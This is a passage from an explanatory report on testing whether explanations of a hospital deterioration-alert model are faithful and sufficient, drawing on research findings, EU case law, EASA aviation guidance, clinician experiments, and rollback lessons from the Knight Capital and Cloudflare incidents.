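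In the last test, the developer adds an invented bed code to a copy of the training records, changes the outcomes so that patients with code 7 deteriorate more often, and trains a copy of the model on those records. After confirming that the code affects the copy's scores, the developer checks whether the explanations list it. They also add a decoy of random numbers, which the explanations should not list. The developer knows in advance what the explanations should list, but only for the copy of the model.

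The hospital could run these tests on 200 alerts from its silent trial and record the results like this:

| Test | Pass | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the three listed inputs | Score falls further than with three random unlisted inputs in 90% of alerts | Do not show the explanation |
| Keep only the three listed inputs | Score stays above the alert threshold in 80% of alerts | List more inputs, or stop claiming that these were enough |
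| Shuffle outcomes and retrain | Average rank correlation between old and new explanations is below 0.2 | Try a planted cause before rejecting the method |
| Change inputs within measurement error | Same three inputs in 95% of alerts where the score moves by less than 1 point | Average over several small changes, then retest |
| Retrain five times | Same top input in at least four of the five models, in 80% of alerts | Show related inputs as one group |
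| Compare with a second method | At least two of the three inputs match, with the same direction, in 80% of alerts | Test the disputed inputs directly on the model |
| Plant a cause and a decoy | Cause listed for 95% of affected patients, decoy for under 5% | Use another method |

The pass marks are starting points, and the hospital should set its own before it sees any results. With 200 alerts, a pass rate of 90% is uncertain by about 4 percentage points either way. The record should also name the model version, the explanation software and the comparison patients. Four of the tests require only running the model on altered records. The three that involve training usually need the supplier's help, in which case the hospital should choose the planted cause itself.

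### Negative findings from 2018 to 2022

These tests grew out of a series of disappointing results. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) examined methods that highlight the parts of an image a neural network supposedly relied on. They replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and separately trained networks on shuffled labels. Two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same pictures when the weights were random, and those pictures resembled the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines without any training. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed because their pictures changed. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible even though the signs of the attributions no longer matched the original ones.

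An inspector checking composite panels in infrared could be misled in the same way. A highlighted outline around a warm patch may only show that the patch has an edge, not that the model recognised trapped water. However, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the random-weights test depend on the images. On images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, both plain and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the test. A method that fails the test should therefore be tried on images with a planted, known cause before it is discarded.

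Developers can also make a model's explanations misleading on purpose. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a developer can build a model that decides entirely by race and still get LIME and SHAP explanations that do not list race as important. A supplier's explanations are therefore poor evidence that a model is unbiased. Comparing error rates between groups avoids this weakness because it uses the alerts patients actually received.

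In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied how often explanation methods contradict each other. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 said they had often encountered such disagreements. The team then compared six methods on four datasets, measuring how many of the top inputs two explanations shared and whether those inputs had the same rank and direction. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced opposed rankings for at least several people. On news articles, most pairs agreed on the rank of fewer than 10% of the top words. Agreement on images depended on whether the methods ranked patches or pixels. LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 on large patches, while two gradient methods had a correlation of 0.001 on single pixels.

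In a second study, 86% of practitioners' responses to these conflicts were either an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or an admission that they did not know what to do. Participants chose SHAP in two-thirds of the disagreements that involved it. A method's popularity is weak evidence that its explanations are faithful to the model. The assessor can get better evidence by altering the disputed input and running the model.

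Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit on attribution methods that have two properties, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients do. First, the attributions must add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output. Second, if the model is a sum of separate effects, one for each input, an input's attribution must depend only on that input's effect. Suppose someone uses such an attribution to judge whether a slightly higher lactate would raise or lower the score. For flexible models such as neural networks, the guaranteed sensitivity and specificity of that judgement add up to at most 100%, which is no better than a coin toss.

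This is because the attribution depends on the comparison patients as well as the patient in question. Two models can respond to lactate in opposite ways near this patient but still give it the same attribution, if their differences elsewhere offset the opposite responses. The theorem concerns the worst case and does not apply to simple classes such as linear models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing when used to identify the direction of an input's effect or whether the input had a noticeable effect. LIME and plain gradients could do better on simple tables of data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

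The 9 points for lactate are still a correct share of the difference from the baseline under the Shapley rule, but they don't show how the score would change if lactate were higher. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times to find that out. Twenty runs with lactate at different levels and everything else fixed would show the nurse's team how the score responds for this patient.

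### Findings and replies in 2025 and 2026

In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) repeated the COMPAS experiment on hidden bias and found that some combinations of LIME and SHAP detected the bias substantially better than either method alone. Using such a combination makes bias harder to hide, but a developer who knew about it might design around it.

*XALIGN* (2026) treats agreement between methods as a practical sign of a robust explanation, and disagreement as a reason to investigate before acting on a prediction. On German credit data, three methods gave similar patterns for the loan's duration and amount. But two of the three calculate Shapley values, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The hospital's second method should work on a different principle from its first.

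Retraining is a more basic problem. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when inputs carry the same information, no method can rank them all in an order that is both stable under retraining and true to each model. If lactate and blood acidity were interchangeable, one training run might produce a model that relied on lactate and the next might produce one that relied on acidity, so a faithful ranking would have to reverse. Caraker and colleagues found unstable attributions in 68% of 77 public datasets, and probably missed some cases.

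They recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie when two inputs cannot be separated. This cut reversals below 1%, but the average describes all of those models, and the ward uses only one. The averaged values are better for deciding which measurements matter in general. To explain a particular alert, the hospital needs the attribution from the model that raised it, with lactate and acidity shown as a group.

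*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024, revised April 2026) raises a deeper objection. Suppose a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Since normal blood pressure changes with age, the model may need age to determine whether a reading is high. SHAP and LIME will then assign importance to age, although age alone gives no information about a patient's risk of disease. The removal test will confirm that importance, because the model gets worse without age.

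That credit is correct under the definition of a faithful explanation, since age did help to drive the output. Haufe and colleagues worry that people will draw further conclusions from it. A doctor might reject a correct alert because age seems irrelevant, or come to believe that age causes the disease. They propose testing explanation methods on artificial data where it is known which inputs are related to the outcome. The hospital can also reduce the danger by labelling the list "inputs the score used" instead of "risk factors".

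The tests themselves need checking too. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) damaged explanations by adding random noise or by shuffling the effects of each input among its values, then checked whether six quality measures scored the originals higher. Faithfulness correlation, which removes random groups of inputs and compares the effect with their attributions, scored the original higher 98% of the time. Infidelity, also widely used, scored the shuffled version higher in about 65% of cases. Two measures that reward short, concentrated explanations also scored the damaged version higher about two times in three. A hospital should shuffle a few explanations itself and confirm that its chosen test gives them lower scores than the originals.

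Selbæk and Hammer's own test adds up the effects reported in an explanation and checks how well the total reproduces the model's predictions on new data. A score of 1 means perfect reproduction, and 0 means no better than always predicting the average. Across 13 real datasets, SHAP averaged 0.80 and LIME 0.54. Rescaling LIME's effects raised its average to 0.76, which means much of its shortfall came from understating them. The test detected damage about as well as faithfulness correlation did. Neither test measures whether a person would understand the explanation.

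### Readable models instead of explained ones

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that high-stakes decisions should not depend on explanations of black-box models. Such an explanation must sometimes be wrong, she writes, because a perfectly faithful one could replace the model. If it matches the model 90% of the time, users cannot tell which 10% of cases to distrust. Even a close imitation may work differently from the original. ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simple model that used race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on factors correlated with race, such as age and criminal history.

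Rudin also disputes that readable models are less accurate when the inputs are meaningful facts in a table, as they are on the ward. Three rules based on age and past crimes predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks entered each of 130 inputs with a 1% chance of error, about 73% of the forms would contain at least one mistake. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained more by reading the models and finding and correcting faults in the data.

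The case against Rudin is strongest where a black box is more accurate than an interpretable model. *Data over dialogue* (2025) describes the ethicist Alex John London's view that medicine should then choose accuracy, because a less accurate model leaves patients worse off. It also cites a citizen jury study in which participants were less likely to put interpretability before accuracy in health care than in other fields. Others point out that doctors cannot fully explain their own judgements either. But a more accurate model does not guarantee better outcomes, as *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) notes.

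Findings are mixed on how much accuracy readable models lose. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews a comparison on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks, in which readable models were only slightly less accurate than opaque ones. It also reviews a study of public policy problems that found no direct trade-off. Selbæk and Hammer report an average AUROC of 0.917 for black boxes and 0.900 for a readable model that adds up one curve per input. A predictor rebuilt from SHAP explanations reached 0.895, and they take this as support for combining a black box with explanations.

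The same figures can support Rudin's argument. The readable model was slightly more accurate than the predictor rebuilt from the explanations, and readers can see exactly how it calculates its predictions. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the black box's remaining advantage to interactions between inputs, which explanations of this kind cannot show. A hospital that chose the black box would therefore gain accuracy from interactions that its explanations left out.

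Haufe and colleagues point out that even a readable model, such as a simple weighted sum, can give a large weight to an input unrelated to the outcome, so users can misread its weights in the same way as SHAP values. A weighted sum is also readable only while it is small, and few nurses could follow one with 200 terms.

For the ward alert, the hospital should ask for a readable model trained on the same data as the black box and run both on the same 1,000 deteriorations. The old rule is the wrong comparison because nobody fitted it to this hospital's records. If the readable model found 790 of the deteriorations and the black box 800, choosing the readable one would mean missing one more patient every ten days. In return, staff could check every score line by line and see what changed with each update. If the readable model found only 700, it would miss one more patient a day than the black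 box, and the hospital would have good reason to keep the black box and test its explanations.

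## Judging whether explanations are sufficient for the people who rely on them

An explanation can pass the faithfulness tests and still be useless to a nurse. Suppose the screen correctly lists lactate, breathing rate and age as the inputs behind an alert, but the laboratory has filed another patient's lactate result under this patient's name. The list is faithful to the model, but the nurse can't tell from it that the lactate result belongs to someone else. An explanation is sufficient when it is faithful and lets a named person do a named task, so an assessor has to name the person and the task before judging it.

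### Four people and four tasks

For the ward alert, the hospital might write them down like this:

| Person | Task | What the person needs | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Notice a wrong alert | The readings behind the score, with their times and sources, legible in under a minute | Nurses miss more than 2 in 10 planted wrong alerts, or begin to dismiss correct ones |
| Validator | Challenge the model before release | The model's behaviour across the whole range of inputs, and the means to run it | The validator approves a copy of the model with a serious planted flaw |
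| Patient | Contest a decision | Which of their data counted, and what would have changed the result, in plain words | The patient can't tell which fact to dispute |
| Investigator | Reconstruct an event | Inputs, score, model version, screen and staff actions, in order of time | Rerunning the model gives a different score, or the sequence has a gap |

For the nurse, the hospital has to define "wrong" carefully, because most of the day's 19 false alerts are not mistakes that anyone could have spotted. If a patient with a 20% risk stays well, the alert was false, but the model may have been right about the risk. An explanation can help only when there is a fault to find, such as a misfiled blood result, a breathing rate typed as 28 instead of 18, or a lactate measured before yesterday's treatment. The nurse examines every flagged patient anyway, so rejecting an alert means deciding not to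 call the doctor.

The validator needs a different kind of explanation. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), distinguishes global explanations, which describe a model's overall behaviour, from local ones, which describe a single output. Validators and regulators mostly need global explanations, while a customer refused a loan needs a local one. A hundred explanations of single alerts might never reveal that the model lowers the score of everyone on one ward. The hospital can test whether the explanations are sufficient for a validator by asking the supplier to build that flaw into a copy of the model and giving the validator two days to find it.

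Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found that regulators disagree about what should happen when a supplier refuses to help. Under Japan's guidance, validation may have to use the best information available, whereas the central bank of the United Arab Emirates considers a purchased model unfit for purpose if the firm does not fully understand it. They also cite a 2024 UK survey in which half of the financial firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties.

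### The patient's right to an explanation

EU law gives some people a right to an explanation. The main ruling is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. When she asked how it had reached that result, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it supplied even suggested that she was creditworthy.

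The Austrian court asked an expert what information she was entitled to. The expert's list included the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different facts received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list other scores it had produced by the same rule over a year, so that she could check the company's answer.

The CJEU instead held that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would meet that standard. The company must give the explanation even if the calculation is complex. The Court suggested that it could be enough to say how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

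The words "actually applied" also make faithfulness part of the legal test, so a clear account of a calculation that the company did not use would fail. The CJEU press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) explains that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

The right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The Court interpreted "solely" broadly in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling. According to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, a credit score is itself an automated decision under that ruling if another company "draws strongly" on it when making or ending a contract.

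The ward alert probably falls outside the right, because a nurse examines the patient and a doctor decides on treatment. It would come much closer to being covered if the hospital refused intensive care to everyone below a certain score, or if doctors always followed the score in practice. SCHUFA concerned contracts, so it is uncertain how far its reasoning extends to hospital care. Patients can ask to see their own data and have errors corrected, whether or not a machine made the decision.

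The hospital should meet the Court's standard even where it doesn't have to. Suppose a patient deteriorated overnight without an alert, and the family asks why. The hospital could tell them that the record showed a breathing rate of 18 breaths a minute, and that a rate of 26 would have set off an alert. A daughter who remembers her father gasping for breath could then argue that the recorded rate was wrong. If the hospital said only that the model weighs 30 clinical variables, the family would have nothing to dispute. But several counterfactuals can be true at once, so a hospital could choose the one least likely to embarrass it. To prevent this, it should decide in advance how to choose them, for example by always giving the three smallest changes that would have altered the result.

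### EASA's objectives for aviation

EASA set out 19 explainability objectives in its 2024 concept paper. The first nine (EXP-01 to EXP-09) concern engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators. The other ten concern end users such as pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers, and ask the company seeking approval to:

- work out which outputs need an explanation (EXP-10);
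- present it clearly, and make it relevant enough for the user to judge whether the system's decision is appropriate (EXP-11 and EXP-12);
- match the amount of detail to the task, the situation and the user's expertise and trust, and let users adjust it where the system allows (EXP-13 and EXP-14);
- decide when it should appear, and offer more on request (EXP-15 and EXP-16);
- make sure that it is valid (EXP-17);
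- train users to respond when the system is outside its operating limits or unsure of its output, and warn them of unsafe conditions in time to act (EXP-18 and EXP-19).

EXP-12 comes closest to sufficiency because its criterion is what the user can do with the explanation. The concept paper describes what such an explanation might contain but doesn't set a pass mark. It gives no method for EXP-17. A company could therefore claim to meet both with a well-designed screen that nobody had tested on users.

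EASA points out that an explanation warning of a malfunction will not, and should not, raise the user's trust. A survey showing that nurses trust the alert more with explanations is therefore no evidence that the explanations work. EASA also treats training as explanation given in advance, because people under time pressure can absorb very little from a screen. For example, a nurse who has learned in training that the model ignores fluid balance does not need a reminder with each alert.

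Under EXP-09, investigators should have records that explain, after the event, how the system behaved and interacted with the user. Recording should start automatically, capture inputs and outputs in order, and show when communication between the user and the system broke down. For the hospital, this means storing each score with the input values as they arrived, the model version, the threshold, what the screen showed and what the nurse did next. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short, since a family can complain a year later. To test the records, the hospital can pick 20 old alerts at random and ask someone outside the team to reproduce each score and the sequence of events. If any attempt fails, the hospital needs to repair its record-keeping.

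None of this is binding yet, because the EASA paper is guidance and the rules that would replace it are unfinished. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 and presents it as aviation's response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported on 10 September that comments had closed in March and that the agency had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual parts of aviation. EASA (2026) also released a draft third issue of the concept paper, which covers more kinds of AI and more advanced automation, and took comments until 12 August.

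The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants a stricter standard. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it calls black-box systems unsuitable for aircraft, air traffic control and maintenance if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. Taken literally, this would exclude many neural networks, perhaps including the one that marks damage in infrared images of composite panels.

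### Whether explanations help people catch errors

The best-known experiment on doctors had discouraging results. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 US hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. The clinicians saw some predictions from a normal model and others from models with a deliberate bias, such as one that rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. About half also saw heatmaps of the parts of the X-ray behind each prediction. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were correct 73.0% of the time.

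| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Normal model, no explanation | +2.9 points |
| Normal model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

With the biased models, explanations recovered about 2.3 of the lost points (interval −2.7 to 7.2). The experiment therefore did not show that explanations protect clinicians from a bad model, but it did not rule out a modest benefit. Two-thirds of the participants had not known that such models could be systematically biased, so training might have changed the result. The experiment tested only heatmaps, and a list of inputs might do better or worse.

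Later work suggests that explanations can make people follow a model more closely without making them better judges of it. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), Hur and colleagues asked 63 surgeons and physicians to decide how much blood to order before an operation, then let them revise their decisions after seeing a model's advice. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), they scored 0.50 with the advice alone, 0.61 with a SHAP plot added, and 0.73 with a SHAP plot and a clinical explanation in words. Following the model more closely helps when its advice is right, but would do harm on the ward when the advice is based on another patient's lactate result.

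Explanations can also make some people less accurate even when the average error falls. Nicolson and colleagues, in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), studied sonographers who estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Seeing the model's estimate cut their mean error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Adding explanations reduced it to 14.3 days, but this further improvement could be due to chance, and some sonographers did worse with explanations than without them.

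Other results are clearly positive. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024), Senoner and colleagues had factory workers make 9,600 judgements about whether electronic products were defective. Workers who saw heatmaps did 7.7 percentage points better (interval 3.3 to 12.0) than those who saw only the model's score. Among radiologists looking for lung lesions, the gain was 4.7 points.

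A likely reason for the difference is how easily the user can check what the explanation points to. A worker can inspect a highlighted solder joint. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found support for this in 2023, in five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced blind reliance when they made checking the answer easier than working it out. Jabbour's clinicians had a harder task, because a highlighted patch on an X-ray doesn't show what the model detected there. On the ward, a nurse can check the time of a lactate sample in seconds but cannot check whether "age 78" should have added four points of risk. This favours showing times and sources over more precise attributions, though only a test with the hospital's own nurses can confirm it.

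### A test with planted wrong alerts

The hospital can build the test from alerts recorded during the silent trial, so no patient is at risk. A doctor and a data engineer plant faults in copies of real records, and a second doctor confirms that a careful nurse could find each fault from the screen and the notes. The hospital randomly assigns 80 nurses to two groups of 40. One group sees the explanations, and the other sees the same readings and times without the list of reasons. This way, the test measures the effect of the reasons and not of the readings and times, which any good display would include.

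Each nurse works through 30 cases in random order and under realistic time pressure. Ten have wrong alerts, ten have correct ones, and ten have no alert, although some of these patients are deteriorating. The exercise includes cases without alerts because an explanation beside an alert can't help patients the model misses, and nurses who have come to trust the explanations may look less carefully at patients without one. Nobody tells the nurses how many alerts are wrong, but faults are far more common in the exercise than at work. Nurses will therefore probably watch for them more closely than usual, and the results will somewhat overstate how well they catch faults at work.

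Suppose the results are:

| | Without explanations | With explanations | Difference (simple 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong alerts rejected | 200 of 400 (50%) | 220 of 400 (55%) | +5 points (−2 to 12) |
| Correct alerts accepted | 360 of 400 (90%) | 340 of 400 (85%) | −5 points (−10 to 0) |

The interval for the first row includes zero, so the hospital has not shown a benefit. The true interval is wider still, because the 400 answers in each group come from only 40 people, and a sceptical nurse tends to reject many alerts. With *m* answers per nurse and a correlation of *ρ* between answers from the same nurse, the variance grows by a factor of

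1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*.

With ten answers each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9. The interval becomes √1.9 ≈ 1.4 times as wide and runs from about −4.5 to 14.5 points.

The second row may matter more than the first. If it reflects a real effect, the explanations made nurses more suspicious of every alert and no better at telling wrong ones from right ones. Over ten days, the ward has on average 80 correct alerts and perhaps 20 with a fault that a nurse could find. With explanations, nurses would reject one more of the faulty alerts but also dismiss four more of the correct ones. The model finds only ten more patients than the old rule over the same period, so the hospital would lose up to four-tenths of that advantage.

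Few hospitals could run a test large enough to show whether a 5-point gain is real. An 80% chance of detecting that gain would require about 300 nurses per group, each answering ten wrong alerts. Detecting a 20-point gain would require only about 18 nurses per group. The hospital should therefore design the test to detect large improvements and ignore small ones, which would hardly change the nurses' work.

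Claim 5 also requires nurses to recognise at least 8 in 10 planted wrong alerts. At 55%, the display fails whether or not it beats the alternative. With 40 nurses, the hospital would need an observed rate of about 85% to be confident that the true rate is at least 80%. Because the claim covers only wrong alerts, nurses could meet it by rejecting every alert, so the hospital should also require them to accept a minimum share of correct alerts, such as 90%.

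### Whether proven performance can replace an explanation

If explanations help so little, a hospital might reasonably ask whether it needs them. Alex John London, as mentioned earlier, prefers accuracy over readable models. London's 2019 article defends this preference with the example of aspirin, which doctors prescribed for decades without knowing how it worked. London argues that medical theories about causes are often incomplete or wrong, so careful tests of whether something works deserve more weight than an explanation of why.

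In *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in health care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam reach a similar position by examining the weaknesses of explanation methods. They argue that current explanations cannot reassure anyone about a single decision. A heatmap shows where the model found something but not what it found, and people tend to assume it found what a sensible doctor would have seen there. They would rely on thorough validation and reserve explanations for developers looking for faults.

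One reply is that a model is less stable than a drug, because a new laboratory code can change the model's inputs overnight. London could answer that this calls for continued monitoring, which explanations don't replace. A harder problem is that performance is an average. Knowing that 30% of alerts are correct does not help a nurse decide about the alert on the screen, although the experiments suggest that an explanation often doesn't help either.

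Evidence that a model performs well is not enough for the patient or the investigator. Someone whose record contains the wrong breathing rate cannot discover the error from the model's 80% sensitivity, and the Court of Justice did not accept complexity as an excuse. Still, the investigator mostly needs good records, and the patient mostly needs a counterfactual. A hospital can produce both for a black box by storing its inputs and running it again. London and Ghassemi's team are most persuasive about the explanations shown to doctors and nurses at the moment of decision. EASA wants both evidence of performance and explanations, but performance comes first, because EASA considers explanations impractical without confidence in a system's performance.

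Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose a compromise for banks and insurers, which they offer as their own view and not that of the BIS. They notice an irony in existing guidance on model risk: a model that is hard to explain gets a higher risk rating, which in turn makes explaining it more important. As a first step, they would have developers justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one by comparing their performance under widely different conditions. Beyond that, regulators could accept a model that falls somewhat short of the explainability standard if its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better". In return, the firm would add safeguards:

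- frequent tests of the model's stability, some by outsiders, and continuous monitoring of its outputs;
- stronger data controls and human oversight;
- automatic circuit breakers that stop the model in extreme or unexpected situations;
- for uses with serious consequences, readiness to stop using the model quickly once a flaw appears.

On the ward, a black box would not qualify for this exemption if it found ten more patients in 1,000 than a readable model, but it might if it found a hundred more. The paper also reports a compromise suggested by insurance supervisors, in which firms could use complex models only to challenge simpler ones. The hospital could use the readable model to raise alerts, run the black box in the background, and have a doctor review the patients on whom the two models differ.

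Human oversight is the weak point of the proposal. If nurses recognise only 55% of planted wrong alerts, their judgement cannot make up for a model that nobody can explain, and the hospital should not list that judgement as a safeguard. The hospital would have to depend on protections that work without anyone understanding the score, such as automatic checks for misfiled or outdated results, unchanged nursing rounds, and a fallback that staff have practised.

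## Preparing a rollback before release

A rollback withdraws the current release and returns the process to a tested fallback. For the ward alert, claim 6 requires that every ward can return to the old scoring rule within an hour. The hospital has to do most of the work for this before launch, because a ward could miss that limit if nobody kept the old settings or if many of the night staff had never used the rule.

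### What a release contains

It is tempting to think of a release as a model file. But an older model may depend on older input definitions and data transformations, so *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) treats the whole configuration as the unit of rollback. Suppose the hospital has replaced version 1 of the alert with version 2 and now wants version 1 back. It needs all of the following:

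| Part | Example on the ward | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers that version 1 learned in training | Staff have to retrain, and get a different model |
| Code | The program that loads the weights and calculates scores | Version 2's program cannot load version 1's file |
| Input definitions | Lactate means the latest result within 24 hours, in mmol/L | Version 1 receives lactate in mg/dL, where the same result is a number nine times as large |
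| Preprocessing | A typical value replaces a missing lactate | A missing lactate becomes zero, and the patient's risk looks too low |
| Calibration and threshold | Version 1 raises an alert at 12%, version 2 at 20% | Version 1 runs with a threshold of 20% and misses patients it used to flag |
| Settings | The daily run starts at 7:30 a.m. | The run starts before the morning blood results arrive |
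| Software dependencies | The exact versions of the numerical libraries | The model does not load, or some scores change |
| Staff instructions | How to read a score and what to do about it | A nurse reads 7 points on the old rule as a 7% risk |

A wrong threshold is much harder to notice than a missing program, because the system still runs and the screen looks normal, but the wards get fewer alerts.

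An unchanged model file can behave differently after a software update. *Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026) describes a tool that records a digital fingerprint of the file and the versions of the libraries it relies on, then checks both for changes before anyone loads the model. In 14 test scenarios, it flagged the relevant updates and ignored unrelated ones. Checking a one-gigabyte file took about three seconds. However, comparing version numbers does not prove whether the model's scores have changed.

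Version labels do not reliably show which updates are harmless. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) cites a 2017 study in which about a third of library releases contained changes that could break programs using them, despite what their labels implied. The hospital should therefore store the libraries themselves with each release. *Beyond the Parameter Monolith* (2026), a paper on language models, adds that even selecting the complete older version does not guarantee identical outputs on different hardware or software. The hospital must run the restored version on a fixed set of cases to find out whether its outputs have changed.

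### Knight Capital's partial rollback

On 1 August 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost over $460 million after a software release reached only seven of its eight order-routing servers. The software was not a predictive model, but the same mistake could happen with one. The fullest account is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

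Knight had written new code for a stock exchange programme that began that day. The code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and it reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to the servers over several days but missed one of the eight, and nobody checked the work. When flagged orders reached that server, they started Power Peg. In 2005, Knight had moved the code that counted completed trades, without retesting Power Peg, so the server kept trading after an order was filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into 4 million trades.

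Staff tried to repair the system while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Incoming orders still carried the flag, which now started Power Peg on those servers too, and the losses grew.

Before the release, the old code had done no harm because no order carried the flag. Knight's staff restored the old code while orders still carried the flag, a combination nobody had tested. The hospital would make the same mistake if it reinstalled version 1 while the laboratory feed kept sending results in version 2's units. Amazon's engineers drew a similar lesson from their database service, DynamoDB. In a 2022 paper quoted by Willison (2022), they warn that the state after a rollback may differ from the original state, and that testing often leaves out the rollback procedure.

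The SEC found that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the loss. Knight's computers had also sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning the Power Peg error before the market opened, but nobody had set them up as alerts or acted on them. The company had given its technicians no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

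### Choosing a fallback and testing it

At launch, the hospital's main fallback is the old scoring rule, which finds 7 of the day's 10 deteriorating patients. Returning to it helps only if the model finds fewer than 7. If the model's sensitivity fell to 60%, it would find 6, and the old rule would find one more patient a day unless it had weakened too.

Once version 2 is in use, version 1 becomes another possible fallback. It may well find more patients than the rule, and nurses already know how to read its scores. But it depends on the same data feed as version 2, so a failed feed would disable both. Its accuracy may also have declined since the hospital last relied on it. The hospital can measure any decline by running version 1 in the background, as in a silent trial.

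If the feed fails, nurses can still use the old rule as long as they can work it out on paper from readings they have taken themselves. The hospital can test this by giving 20 nurses from different shifts ten cases each, then checking their answers and how long they took. A nurse who adds up the points wrongly may miss a patient the computer would have flagged, so the rule's 70% sensitivity may not hold on paper.

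If staff can use neither a model nor the rule, they have to review every patient by hand. At 3 minutes each, 200 patients a day take 10 staff hours. Three nurses could finish in 3 hours and 20 minutes, if the hospital can release them from other work. It may manage this for a day, but a month of manual review would take 300 hours, which needs a budget and a rota. The 3-minute estimate also needs testing, because at 5 minutes per review the daily total rises to nearly 17 hours.

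To measure how many deteriorating patients a manual review would find, a doctor could mix the records of 50 patients who deteriorated with those of 950 who did not, and ask several nurses to pick out the patients at risk. The mix should match the 5% rate on the wards, because nurses who expected half the patients to deteriorate would search harder than usual. If they found only 30 of the 50, manual review would probably be no better than the rule, while taking far more time.

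*Deployment and Monitoring of AI systems*, a training text hosted by the EU, recommends written instructions for likely incidents and mentions switching to a safe backup model. Which backup is safe depends on what has failed. Version 1 can replace a faulty version 2, but if a feed fails, staff should use the paper rule instead. The instructions should name a fallback for each kind of failure so that the engineer on duty does not have to choose one during an incident.

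### Cloudflare's oversized file

Cloudflare carries web traffic for other companies' sites and uses a predictive model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. Every five minutes, the company regenerated a file listing the model's inputs and sent it to its whole network. This file caused Cloudflare's worst outage since 2019 (Cloudflare, 2025).

On 18 November 2025, engineers changed the access permissions of a database. The query that built the file listing the model's inputs then started returning duplicate entries. The model used only about 60 inputs, but the duplicates pushed the file past the software's limit of 200. The software crashed, and visitors to customers' sites saw error pages.

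The first errors reached customers at 11:28. Only part of the database had received the change, so the query sometimes produced good files and sometimes bad ones. The network kept recovering and failing again, which led engineers to suspect an attack. By 13:37 they were confident that the file was the cause and began working to restore an earlier version. They stopped the creation of new files at 14:24 and had a known good file in place worldwide by 14:30. The last services recovered at 17:06.

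The engineers took more than two hours to find the cause and less than one to restore the file. They had to stop the production of new files before restoring the good one, because a bad file could otherwise have replaced it within minutes. Similarly, a hospital whose software recalculates the alert threshold every night would need to switch off that job before restoring the old threshold.

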